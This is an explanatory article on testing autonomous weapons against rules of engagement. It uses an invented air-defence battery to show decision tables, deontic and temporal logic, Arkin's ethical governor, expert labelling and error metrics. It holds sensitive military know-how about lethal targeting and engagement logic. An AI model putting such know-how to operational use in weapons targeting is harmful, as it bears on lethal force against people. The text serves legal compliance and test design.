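# Testing autonomous weapons against rules of engagement

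## What does testing a weapon against rules of engagement involve?

An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Rules of engagement are orders from competent military authority that state when, where and against whom troops may use force. Testing the weapon against these rules means finding out whether its attacks stay within them before anyone relies on it.

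*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A soldier applies the rules of engagement at the moment of firing, but an autonomous weapon's software may apply them hours after the last human decision, so the people responsible have to check its behaviour in advance. They test it in encounters, in which the weapon meets an object and can attack, hold fire or refer the decision to an operator. Before each encounter, the testers write down what the rules in force allow, forbid or require, and afterwards they compare this with what the weapon did. One successful demonstration is little evidence that the weapon will comply in future, because the rules change with the mission and sometimes within a day.

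### Which weapons count as autonomous

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to attack it.) The definition depends on who selects the target. The sophistication of the machine is irrelevant, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, points out.

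A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still automatically find and track objects, draw the operator's attention to them, time the shot, and home in on the target. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but "any aircraft of this model" is too general.

Under the directive, operator-supervised systems are a kind of autonomous weapon system. The operator watches and can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon does not wait for approval. Much of the public debate uses other terms for the same distinctions, with a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" where nobody supervises.

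Other definitions differ, some widely. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) sort them into a broad "standard view", exemplified by the American wording, and a "demanding view" that reserves the term for more capable machines. Britain's defence ministry once counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the ministry to declare that it had no autonomous weapons. Under the broad view, armies have had autonomous weapons, such as missile interceptors, for decades. Landmines also fit the broad wording, though the US directive expressly excludes mines.

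The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard offer one of the demanding definitions, which mentions systems that can change their own rules of operation while in use. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could properly test such a system, so the definition would condemn autonomous weapons in advance. Their objection is weaker than they suggest, because the wording they quote makes that ability optional. But they are right about testing, since a test result describes the software that the testers ran and no longer describes a weapon that has since rewritten its own software.

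In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. By November Lundgren and Wood were quoting one that the United Nations expert group on the subject had agreed at its recent meetings. It follows the American wording closely but covers only lethal systems, meaning those capable of attacking in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this hardly narrows the definition, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people on the ground. The American text may change soon, because a White House memorandum discussed in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

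The mode in which troops will use a weapon matters more to a tester than its label. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril markets it with an operator "on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Testers would learn a lot from trials in that mode about how well the drone finds targets, but almost nothing about whether it would follow the rules of engagement if it chose targets itself.

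### What rules of engagement are

In the United States, the President and the Secretary of Defense issue the initial rules of engagement, and lower-level commanders add guidance. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a manual for military lawyers, says the rules serve to guide deployed units on the use of force, control the transition from peacetime to combat, and help with planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) sets permanent basic policy for American commanders worldwide, and each mission adds its own rules. The rules matter most when a unit cannot ask higher authority what to do, which is the situation an autonomous weapon is designed to operate in.

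The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the roboticists Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, stresses that rules of engagement must comply fully with that law. A commander may therefore set rules that are stricter than the law, but never looser.

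Commanders often forbid more than the law does, because rules of engagement also reflect policy and mission requirements. For instance, the law might allow a battery to shoot down an enemy aircraft close to a neutral country's border, but a government that fears a wider war might prohibit the shot. A weapon can therefore break its rules of engagement without breaking the law, and a test against the rules has to detect those violations too. Such a test does not replace a legal review of the weapon.

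Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement. They can hardly do so without knowing how the weapon behaves under those rules, which they learn mainly from test results.

### How the rules vary

Rules of engagement vary in how sure a unit must be of what it is shooting at. Positive identification is reasonable certainty, based on observation and other evidence, that an object is a legitimate military target. In air defence, the evidence might be the shape of a radar return, a flight path, a camera image, or the reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. The lack of a reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because friendly aircraft with broken transponders and many civil aircraft don't reply either.

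Rules may also depend on conduct, such as a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent one). American commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against either, according to *Weapons & Use of Force*, a chapter of US Navy training material. Once the appropriate authority has declared a force hostile, however, troops may attack its members without waiting for an act or a sign of intent. A machine must identify what an object is to tell whether it belongs to a declared force, but it must infer intent from what the object does. Intent is also hard to test, because the pilot playing the enemy on a test range is a colleague following a script and has no real hostile intent to detect.

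Whether a weapon may fire also depends on the target's location and surroundings. Arkin and colleagues describe an armed drone that may attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside kill zones that planners have marked beforehand. The drone finds an enemy convoy inside one of these zones. A hospital stands close by to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. Although the convoy is a permitted kind of target in a permitted place, the drone might still be forbidden to fire. It must comply with the law's limit on disproportionate civilian harm, and the rules of engagement may set a lower limit or require a senior officer's consent.

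Air defence adds an order of its own, the weapons control status, which sets how freely a unit may fire:

- **Hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- **Tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

An aircraft that has not been identified as either hostile or friendly may be fired on under weapons free but not under weapons tight, which requires it to be identified as hostile first. The choice of status therefore matters most for unidentified aircraft, and a test with only obvious enemies and obvious friends would miss most of the difference between the two.

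Strictly speaking, a control status is a command measure, not a rule of engagement. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists it with air defence warning conditions and fire control orders as one of three tools the area air defence commander uses to manage the battle. The authority to set it can pass down to the tactical level. The rules of engagement still apply whatever the status is. A status of "free" does not open a closed zone or make an airliner a lawful target, even though an airliner is not "friendly" in the military sense. A commander can also move a unit from free to tight in seconds without changing the rules of engagement. A tester has to record both the control status and the rules of engagement, because the right response in an encounter depends on the two together.

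### An invented air-defence battery

A worked example makes this easier to follow. The battery described here is an invention, and so is every figure attached to it.

The battery guards a fuel depot outside a town. It has a search radar, a camera, a device that sends friend-or-foe queries, and twelve interceptor missiles. The rules of engagement permit attacks only within 10 kilometres of the depot and never over the town, where debris would fall on houses. A civil air route crosses the eastern edge of the zone. One operator watches a screen and can stop any attack, but the battery can fire without the operator's approval, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

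The battery's software sorts the aircraft it detects into hostile drones, unidentified aircraft, and friendly or civil aircraft. "Unidentified" describes how much information the battery has about an aircraft, so the label can be correct when the evidence is weak but a mistake when the evidence clearly shows what the aircraft is.

### From sensing to attack

Suppose the commander has set the status to tight and the radar detects an object 14 kilometres away. The battery first forms a track, a running estimate of the object's position and speed. It sends the query and gets no reply. At this range the camera shows only a speck, so the software classifies the object as unidentified. It then checks the rules, which forbid attacking an unidentified aircraft under tight status. The object is also outside the zone, so the battery holds fire and keeps tracking it. At 8 kilometres the camera resolves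 the outline of an enemy drone, and the software changes the classification to hostile. It then checks the status, the zone and where debris is likely to fall. If all three permit an attack, it selects the drone as a target, chooses when to fire, launches an interceptor and guides it to the drone.

If the commander had ordered "free", the status would have allowed a shot as soon as the object crossed into the zone, before the camera showed anything recognizable, even though the sensors, object and classification would have been the same.

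So for every encounter, testers check whether the system classified the object correctly and whether the rules allowed its action, given the classification it made. Four invented encounters, all inside the permitted zone and under weapons tight, show how a system can pass one check and fail the other.

| What was really there | What the battery took it for | What it did | Classified correctly? | Action allowed, given that classification? |
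|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drone | Hostile drone | Attacked | Yes | Yes |
| Air ambulance | Hostile drone | Attacked | No | Yes |
| Light aircraft, distant and silent | Unidentified aircraft | Attacked | Yes | No |
| Hostile drone | Civil aircraft | Attacked | No | No |

Shooting at the ambulance is a prohibited engagement, meaning an attack that the rules forbade in that encounter, even though the software applied the rules correctly to a target it had misidentified. With the light aircraft, the system identified the target correctly but fired when the status ruled it out. The oddest case is the hostile drone, which the battery classified as a civil aircraft and attacked anyway. Anyone who looked only at the wreckage would count that attack as a success and miss both errors.

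A weapon can also fail by holding fire. A battery that never launched would commit no prohibited engagements, but it would let every drone through to the fuel tanks. The Department of Defense states in its directive that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Testers therefore have to include encounters in which the weapon should fire.

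### The kinds of military testing

Directive 3000.09 requires verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing of these weapons, but its glossary does not define these terms. In ordinary usage they mean the following.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, usually under controlled conditions, to find faults and measure performance against the design requirements. In operational testing, ordinary military users work with the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it can do its job in the field. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that a system built to that specification suits its intended use.

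The last two are easy to confuse, and with rules of engagement the confusion can be harmful. If the specification prohibits the battery from firing while the target is over the town, and engineers confirm that it never does, they have verified the rule. But the commander wanted to keep debris off the houses, and a drone hit at high speed just short of the town may scatter wreckage across it, a problem that only validation would reveal.

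All of this testing depends on ground truth, which is a record of what each object in a test really was and did, made independently of the system's own sensors. For the battery, that record could come from a satellite-navigation logger on every drone and aircraft, a separate range radar, and a signed list of what took off and when. If the testers relied on the battery's own log, they would record the air ambulance as a hostile drone and the attack on it as correct.

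## How can rules of engagement be written as expected behaviour?

Software testers call the source of a test's correct answers an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one the oracle problem. The problem hardly arises for a calculator, because anyone can work out beforehand what 17 times 6 should give. Rules of engagement seldom give a single answer, because most of them permit force without requiring it. Suppose the invented battery, under weapons tight, tracks a hostile drone 8 kilometres from the depot. Firing now, waiting for a better shot and asking the operator would all comply with the rules. A tester who had written down "attack" as the correct answer would wrongly record a violation every time the battery waited.

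An autonomous system exists to decide what to do. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that the system's requirements must therefore specify the available actions and when each one is or is not correct.

### Sets of actions instead of single answers

For each encounter, the testers list which of the battery's three actions (attack, hold fire or refer) comply with every rule in force. These actions form the allowed set, and any other action is forbidden. If the set contains only one action, that action is required. If it contains several, each is permitted. If it is empty, the rules contradict each other and no weapon could pass the test.

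The rules must cover what happens after the weapon refers a decision to an operator, because a busy operator may not answer. Under its invented orders, the battery must hold fire while it waits and treat ten seconds of silence as a refusal. Without these instructions, testers could not tell whether firing after ten seconds of silence was a violation.

### The decision table

A few more invented orders complete the example. Under weapons hold, the battery must refer every hostile aircraft, since firing would require a formal order. Under tight or free, it must attack any hostile drone within 5 kilometres of the depot. Under free, it must refer unidentified aircraft in the civil air route. It leaves friendly and civil aircraft alone without referring them, because a single operator could not respond to a referral for every airliner. These orders give the following allowed sets for aircraft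 inside the 10-kilometre zone and clear of the town.

| Control status | Hostile | Unidentified | Friendly or civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Refer | Hold fire or refer | Hold fire |
| Tight | Within 5 km: attack. Farther out: attack, hold fire or refer | Hold fire or refer | Hold fire |
| Free | Within 5 km: attack. Farther out: attack, hold fire or refer | In the air route: refer. Elsewhere: attack, hold fire or refer | Hold fire |

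The testers remove "attack" from every cell for aircraft over the town or outside the zone. If a hostile drone is over the town but only 4 kilometres from the depot, the table then requires an attack that the rules of engagement forbid, so the allowed set is empty. Only the commander can settle this conflict. In this example, the ban on firing over the town takes priority, and the battery must refer. The Pentagon guidebook gives a similar example of a robot arm required both to avoid touching objects and to grasp a tool.

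The column headings need definitions too. A US Army training task reproduced by the Army Study Guide lists "hostile criteria" separately from the control status, and has the order specify which targets count as hostile and in what circumstances. Testers then choose the column for each encounter based on both the ground truth and what the sensors could have shown, so an enemy drone still too far away for the sensors to identify belongs under "unidentified".

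Self-defence cuts across the whole table, because it can justify a shot under any control status. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a format that suits such exceptions. Each rule has a trigger and a response, followed by exceptions in a fixed order, and the last exception that applies takes priority. The battery's rule might read:

- When the control status forbids an attack, hold fire or refer,
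- unless the aircraft is attacking the battery, in which case an attack is also allowed,
- unless the shot would be over the town, in which case refer.

If the drafter swapped the two exceptions, the battery could fire over the houses to defend itself. If "attacking the battery" included attacks on the depot, weapons hold would restrain very little, because every drone aimed at the fuel tanks would trigger the exception.

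### Deontic logic

Deontic logic expresses duties and permissions precisely. According to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed it from the 1950s to reason about ideal as well as actual behaviour. It has operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). Forbidding an action means obliging someone not to do it, so F(attack) means the same as O(not attack). An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, so P(attack) means "not F(attack)". Apart from its self-defence exception, the "weapons tight" rule can be written as "if the aircraft has not been identified as hostile, F(attack)". Arkin and colleagues suggest using this kind of logic for the laws of war, which already consist of prohibitions, permissions and obligations.

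The word "permitted" is ambiguous. Under the definition above, a required attack is also permitted, since nothing forbids it. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls this weak permission. Strong permission usually means that an act is neither required nor forbidden. The battery has strong permission to attack a hostile drone at 8 kilometres, where it may also hold fire, but only weak permission at 4, where it must fire. If an order lists the attack only as "permitted", testers cannot tell whether holding fire at 4 kilometres is an error. Weak permission also covers anything the drafters forgot to forbid, so it is safer to forbid every attack that no rule expressly allows.

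*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that standard deontic logic has many known paradoxes. One is Ross's paradox, in which a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do that thing or something else. For example, "the battery must refer" implies "the battery must refer or attack", so software that checked only the second duty would accept an attack.

Logicians have proposed alternatives that avoid some of these problems. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) uses one to study Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars, and formally derives undesirable consequences from them. Military drafters could check rules of engagement for faults in the same way before paying for a flight test.

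### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 a team led by Ronald Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated a working prototype of such a rule-checker in simulation. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
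2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "target is within a kill zone" or "target is close to a medical facility".
3. It retrieves the active constraints. Those from the laws of war sit in a long-term store that nobody can change without a special two-key permission, and those from the mission's rules of engagement sit in a short-term store.
4. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.
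5. It checks the obligations. If no active rule requires the attack, the governor blocks it.
6. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
7. It passes the command to the weapon.

Because of the fifth step, the governor never treats an attack as allowed but optional. The robot fires if a rule requires it to and otherwise does not. Nearly every encounter therefore has one right answer, which largely removes the oracle problem. But the commander loses some discretion. The battery has only twelve missiles, and a commander may want it to let a distant drone come closer before firing one.

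In the first of two published scenarios, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, the convoy was between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, and the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill people in the taxi. In both scenarios the drone had already identified its target correctly, which the team acknowledged was a major assumption. The weapon statistics and the limits on civilian harm were also hypothetical. The scenarios therefore show that the logic gives the intended result when its inputs are right, which covers only part of what a weapon has to do.

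### Rules about time and sequence

Many rules concern order and delay, which the decision table doesn't capture because it describes a single moment. Suppose the battery must send a friend-or-foe query and wait three seconds for a reply before it fires, and must obey a change from free to tight within two seconds. Temporal logic can express such rules with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". The first rule would be written as "always, if the battery launches, it sent a query at least three seconds earlier and has received no friendly reply since". A program can then search the test log for launches that break the rule.

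A variant called signal temporal logic handles measured quantities, such as distance and speed. *Algorithmic Ethics* reports that researchers have used it to encode Intel's driving rules and check recorded behaviour against them, but that this work did not cover obligation or uncertainty.

Shea-Blymyer argues that temporal logic alone is the wrong tool for reasoning about obligations because its formulas describe what happens, not what ought to happen. This objection matters most while people are drafting the rules and need to see how duties and permissions interact. Once testers have worked out the allowed sets, they only have to detect departures from them, and temporal logic works well for that.

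### Executable rules of engagement

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes making orders executable by turning rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan into "smart legal instruments", which are legal documents with machine-readable clauses. A planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair paragraphs with exact rules. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The officer who approves the plan would go on record as the person who set its scope.

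Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock would check the clauses and allow the action, deny it, or escalate it to a named commander. For certain kinds of attack, the plan could require approval from the separate interlocks of several officers. The clauses would be on board before launch, so they would still apply if the system lost contact. The system's authority would end at preset limits of area, time and target type.

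This would help testers trace each expected behaviour to a paragraph, a version and an officer. But the proposal is far from a tested method for weapons. Its worked example is a fictional mountain search-and-rescue drone. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions.

Testing can also be circular. Suppose a programmer writes a clause that measures the 10-kilometre limit from the battery's radar, when the order meant from the depot. If the testers take their expected answers from that clause, the battery will pass every test even though it fires outside its zone. The testers should work out the allowed sets independently, from the order as the commander wrote it.

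*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes similar checkers, which block software from taking certain kinds of action without prior authorisation. It also covers "behavioural contracts" for software whose output varies from run to run. Such software cannot guarantee compliance every time, so a contract sets a minimum probability of compliance. This is a sensible pass mark for a series of tests, but it should not be part of the expected behaviour for a single encounter. An attack on an air ambulance is a prohibited engagement even if the battery makes only one such attack in a thousand encounters.

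### Terms that need judgement

All these methods depend on conditions that a machine can evaluate. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", and describes two drafting mistakes. Some engineers specify the behaviour in so much detail that the designer has nothing left to decide, yet they still leave loopholes. For example, a robot arm that must avoid every object on a list may hit one that is not on it. Other engineers delete whatever looks untestable, and the general statement that remains gives the designer too little guidance. The department adds that plans written for people leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them. Rules of engagement have the same weakness because they were written for trained soldiers.

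*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems. It proposes rewriting them as "shall statements", the form that requirements take in defence contracts, so that ethical principles become measurable and testable. Rewording is not enough by itself. Nobody can test "The system shall fire only when hostile intent is confirmed", for example, until someone defines "confirmed". The study recommends a new approach to defining such terms.

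*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses ten machine-readable rules of engagement to constrain and evaluate a language model that helps run a security checkpoint. One rule forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Another tells the system to fall back on defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. The fallback is sensible, but none of the ten rules defines "confirmed" or "ambiguous", so the system still has no standard for the hardest decision, whether the evidence is enough to confirm hostile intent.

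Drafters can define hostile intent by things that sensors measure. Under the battery's orders, an aircraft might count as showing hostile intent if it flies faster than 150 kilometres per hour, descends, and heads straight for the depot. Testers can check precisely whether the battery follows these criteria, but it could follow them perfectly and still misjudge intent. A light aircraft with engine trouble might meet all three conditions, while an enemy drone circling to pick a target would meet none.

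Proportionality, the law's limit on civilian harm, is no easier to define. Arkin's team used a grid that set five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage. The grid allowed no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and even the worst category at the highest. It gives testers a definite answer, but people must still judge how important the target is and decide how much collateral damage to allow at each level of necessity.

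Commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, may be the hardest to encode. Subordinates rely on it when events no longer fit the plan, and nobody can list those events in advance. Suppose the battery has two missiles left and a cheap decoy approaches, followed by something larger. The table permits the battery to shoot at the decoy or to wait, but a commander who wants the fuel depot to survive the night would probably have a strong preference between the two.

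The lawyer Linell Letendre insists that people, not machines, must assess and apply the laws of war. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, urges commanders to bring lawyers and engineers together when setting a weapon's requirements. The same experts can help with the oracle problem. When no formula gives the answer, they can judge each test encounter beforehand and record their decisions.

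### Labelling by a panel

For the battery, the panel might consist of military lawyers and experienced air-defence operators. Each member receives the rules of engagement, the control status, a map and a timeline of what the sensors could have shown. Working alone, each member marks every available action as forbidden, permitted or required, and cites the rule that applies. They should do this before the test, or at least without knowing what the battery did, because people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly.

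The panel will sometimes disagree, and the testers need to know how much. The simplest measure is the share of encounters on which two members gave the same label, but this can mislead. If both forbid most attacks, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a lawyer and an operator judge whether an attack would be allowed in 100 invented encounters.

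| | Operator: forbidden | Operator: allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer: forbidden** | 70 | 14 |
| **Lawyer: allowed** | 4 | 12 |

The lawyer and the operator agree on 82 of the 100 encounters, so p_o is 0.82. The lawyer forbids 84 attacks and the operator 74, so by chance they would both forbid about 62% (0.84 × 0.74) and both allow about 4% (0.16 × 0.26). That makes p_e about 0.66 and kappa about 0.47. The two have achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance, even though they agree on 82% of encounters.

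Cohen's kappa compares two people, so a larger panel needs a related measure such as Fleiss' kappa. Both can be low when one label is very common, even if the members rarely disagree, so testers should also publish the full table. In this table, 14 of the 18 disagreements are attacks that the operator would allow and the lawyer would forbid. Kappa alone would not show this pattern, which suggests that the two read a particular rule differently.

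The next step is to find out why the panel split. If one member misread the map, correcting the mistake resolves the disagreement. If members understood a rule differently, the commander should clarify it and the panel should relabel every affected encounter. Some encounters, such as the one with the descending light aircraft, will remain in dispute because they are close calls. If these were labelled by majority vote, testers could see an attack marked as plainly allowed when two of five experts had thought it unlawful.

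For disputed encounters, testers can make referral to the operator the expected behaviour, provided the operator has time to answer. If there is no time, the commander has to choose a default in advance and accept the consequences, which may be a dead pilot or a burning depot. Testers should report these encounters separately rather than drop them, because testing a battery only on cases where everyone agreed makes the test easy.

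## How is actual behaviour compared with expected behaviour?

Once testers have worked out the set of allowed actions for every encounter, they can mark each action in the log as inside or outside it. The share of actions inside the set gives a quick summary, but it counts shooting at an airliner and failing to refer a drone as equally bad. Testers therefore also need to measure different types of error separately.

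### The basic measures

Four rates cover most of what the battery can do in a single encounter:

- **Prohibited engagement rate** = prohibited engagements ÷ encounters in which the rules forbade an attack
- **Missed engagement rate** = required attacks the battery did not make ÷ encounters in which the rules required an attack
- **Non-use rate** = optional attacks the battery did not make ÷ encounters in which an attack was optional
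- **Referral rate** = referrals to the operator ÷ all encounters

A battery that does not fire when it is permitted to has not violated its orders, because a permission leaves the choice open. It does violate them if it misses a required attack. If testers recorded unused permissions as violations, they would push the engineers towards a battery that fires whenever it may. A commander will still want to know about these cases, since the battery may have missed its best chance to fire and been less effective as a result.

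### Two hundred invented encounters

Suppose the testers prepare 200 encounters, all inside the permitted zone and clear of the town. Fifty involve hostile drones within 5 kilometres of the depot, 100 involve unidentified aircraft, 20 of them in the civil air route, and 50 involve friendly or civil aircraft. The testers run the battery through all 200 under hold, then tight, then free, for a total of 600 runs. These figures and the results below are invented.

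Under tight, the battery attacks 45 of the 50 hostile drones and 6 of the unidentified aircraft, and leaves every friendly and civil aircraft alone. The 5 hostile drones it fails to attack and the 6 prohibited attacks make 11 errors, so its actions agree with the decision table in 189 of 200 encounters, or 94.5%. The rules forbid an attack in 150 encounters, so the prohibited engagement rate is 6 in 150, or 4%. Those 6 attacks are almost 12% of the battery's 51 launches.

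| Control status | Prohibited engagements | Required attacks missed | Optional attacks not made | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 of 200 | None required | None optional | 98% |
| Tight | 6 of 150 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | None optional | 94.5% |
| Free | 1 of 70 (1.4%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 98% |

The battery made four errors under hold, each time ignoring a hostile drone it should have referred. These errors don't appear in the middle columns.

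The battery's actions match the table of expected actions more often under weapons free than under weapons tight. This is weak evidence that the battery behaves better under weapons free, because in 80 of the weapons-free encounters any action counts as correct.

The results also depend on the mix of encounters. All six prohibited engagements under tight involved unidentified aircraft, so the rate was 6% for those and zero for friendly and civil aircraft. If the testers added 200 airliners and the battery engaged none of them, agreement would rise to 97% and the prohibited engagement rate would fall from 4% to 1.7%, with no change to the software. Testers can avoid this distortion by reporting results for each kind of aircraft separately. The 4% is also a rough estimate, since it is based on only six events.

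Testers can't interpret the 60% non-use rate under weapons free until they check what the aircraft actually were. Suppose that, of the 48 aircraft the battery didn't fire at, 15 were enemy drones that the sensors could not identify and 33 were light aircraft. By holding fire, the battery gave up 15 useful shots and spared 33 innocent pilots. It broke no rule in either case, though the commander might reconsider an order that allowed it to shoot at all 48.

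Testers should record the number of referrals per minute as well as the share of encounters referred. Thirty referrals in 200 encounters can overload the operator if they all arrive during a five-minute raid, which leaves ten seconds for each. The battery treats ten seconds without an answer as a refusal, so an operator who falls slightly behind will refuse shots without meaning to. Testers should also record what share of referrals the operator answered in time.

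### Changing only the rules

In a paired test, the testers replay the same radar, camera and friend-or-foe data from each encounter to the same software under every control status. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the status or from randomness in the software, whereas with separate flights it might also come from the weather or the pilots. The testers can measure the randomness by first running each encounter several times under one status.

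Paired testing also assumes that the software is the same in both runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that an agent which retains memory is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. If the battery retains data on the drones it met under hold, that data may partly affect its behaviour under tight. Testers should reset the memory between runs, or vary the order of the statuses if they cannot.

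Some pairs of tests should include encounters in which the correct action changes with the weapons control status. The battery should attack a hostile drone 4 kilometres from the depot under "weapons tight" but refer it under "weapons hold", so a battery that ignored the status would fail one of the two tests. Two hundred encounters with airliners would not expose this fault, because the correct action is to hold fire under every status.

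A commander may also change the status while an aircraft is approaching. Testers then measure the delay:

delay = time at which the battery starts to apply the new rules − time at which the order arrives

A delay in switching rules is easiest to observe when testers send the order just before the battery would have launched. The invented orders allow two seconds for a change from weapons free to weapons tight. Suppose that in 20 trials the battery takes one second 18 times and nine seconds twice. The average of 1.8 seconds is within the limit, but in two trials the battery followed the withdrawn rules for seven seconds too long. Testers should therefore report the longest delay and the number of trials over the limit.

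They should also separate changes that tighten the rules from changes that loosen them, because a battery that is slow to tighten may shoot at an aircraft that the new rules protect, while one that is slow to loosen only misses opportunities to fire. The order should specify whether the battery must divert interceptors already in flight, since otherwise nobody can score the result.

### Tests without a labelled answer

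Labelling the expected behaviour is slow, and experts sometimes disagree. Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem by checking whether the results of related runs are consistent, so nobody has to know the right answer for each run.

Testers can check the software by comparing its results under different control statuses. Under the battery's orders, tight permits every attack that hold permits, and free permits every attack that tight permits. If the software allows an attack under tight, it must therefore also allow it under free. The testers could replay 5,000 recorded radar tracks that no expert has reviewed. Suppose the software allows attacks on 40 of them under tight, but on only 37 of those 40 under free. The other three tracks reveal a fault, whatever the aircraft were. The fault may lie in the software's handling of either status, so engineers still have to find it.

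The comparison should cover which attacks the software classed as permitted, as well as its launches. Under "weapons free", the battery may lawfully wait to attack a drone beyond 5 kilometres that it attacked under "weapons tight". If the log records launches but not permissions, an attack that is missing under the looser status is a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove a fault.

The orders imply other checks of this kind. Adding a friendly reply to the friend-or-foe query should never turn "hold fire" into "attack". Moving an aircraft from open country to the airspace over the town should never make a forbidden attack permissible.

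Metamorphic testing can't replace labelled encounters, because it misses consistent mistakes. Suppose a battery mistakes an air ambulance for a hostile drone and attacks it under both weapons tight and weapons free. It still passes a test that checks only whether every target attacked under weapons tight is also attacked under weapons free. A battery that ignored the weapons control status would also pass.

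### Measuring near misses

Counting violations doesn't distinguish a battery that stayed well inside the rules from one that almost broke them. A version of temporal logic, introduced earlier for rules about order and delay, measures this difference by giving each test a robustness score. The score is positive if the battery obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much.

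If a battery must never fire at a target more than 10 kilometres from the depot, the margin for each launch is 10 kilometres minus the target's distance from the depot. Launches at targets 7, 8.5 and 9.9 kilometres away have margins of 3, 1.5 and 0.1 kilometres. Because the rule applies to every launch, the score for the whole test is the smallest margin, 0.1 kilometres. Another launch at a target 10.4 kilometres away would break the rule and lower the score to −0.4 kilometres.

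If a compound rule requires two conditions to hold, its score is the smaller of their margins. If either condition is enough, the score is the larger margin. If a rule requires something to happen eventually, the score is the best margin reached at any time during the test.

Testers need to scale margins in different units before comparing them. The battery must also wait three seconds after a query before it fires, and a margin of 0.2 seconds can't be compared directly with one of 0.1 kilometres. Testers can divide each margin by the smallest amount that matters in practice, such as half a second or half a kilometre. Choosing that amount is a judgement, so they should publish it.

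Some rules have no natural measure of how close a system came to breaking them. An aircraft, for example, either is an ambulance or is not. Using the gap between the classifier's score and its decision threshold, the score above which it declares an object to be a target, can be badly misleading. If the classifier gives an ambulance a 99% score as a hostile drone, the attack appears to comply with the rule by a wide margin. Robustness scores, which measure this margin, work best for quantities that testers can measure independently of the classifier, such as position and time.

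### Harmless outcomes and forbidden decisions

Suppose the battery fires at an unidentified aircraft under weapons tight, the interceptor's motor fails, and the aircraft flies on. Nobody is hurt, but the battery still made a prohibited engagement when it launched. The same applies if a range safety officer destroys the interceptor in flight, or if the aircraft later turns out to have been an enemy drone. In each case the battery fired without the evidence the rules required, and next time the aircraft might be civilian.

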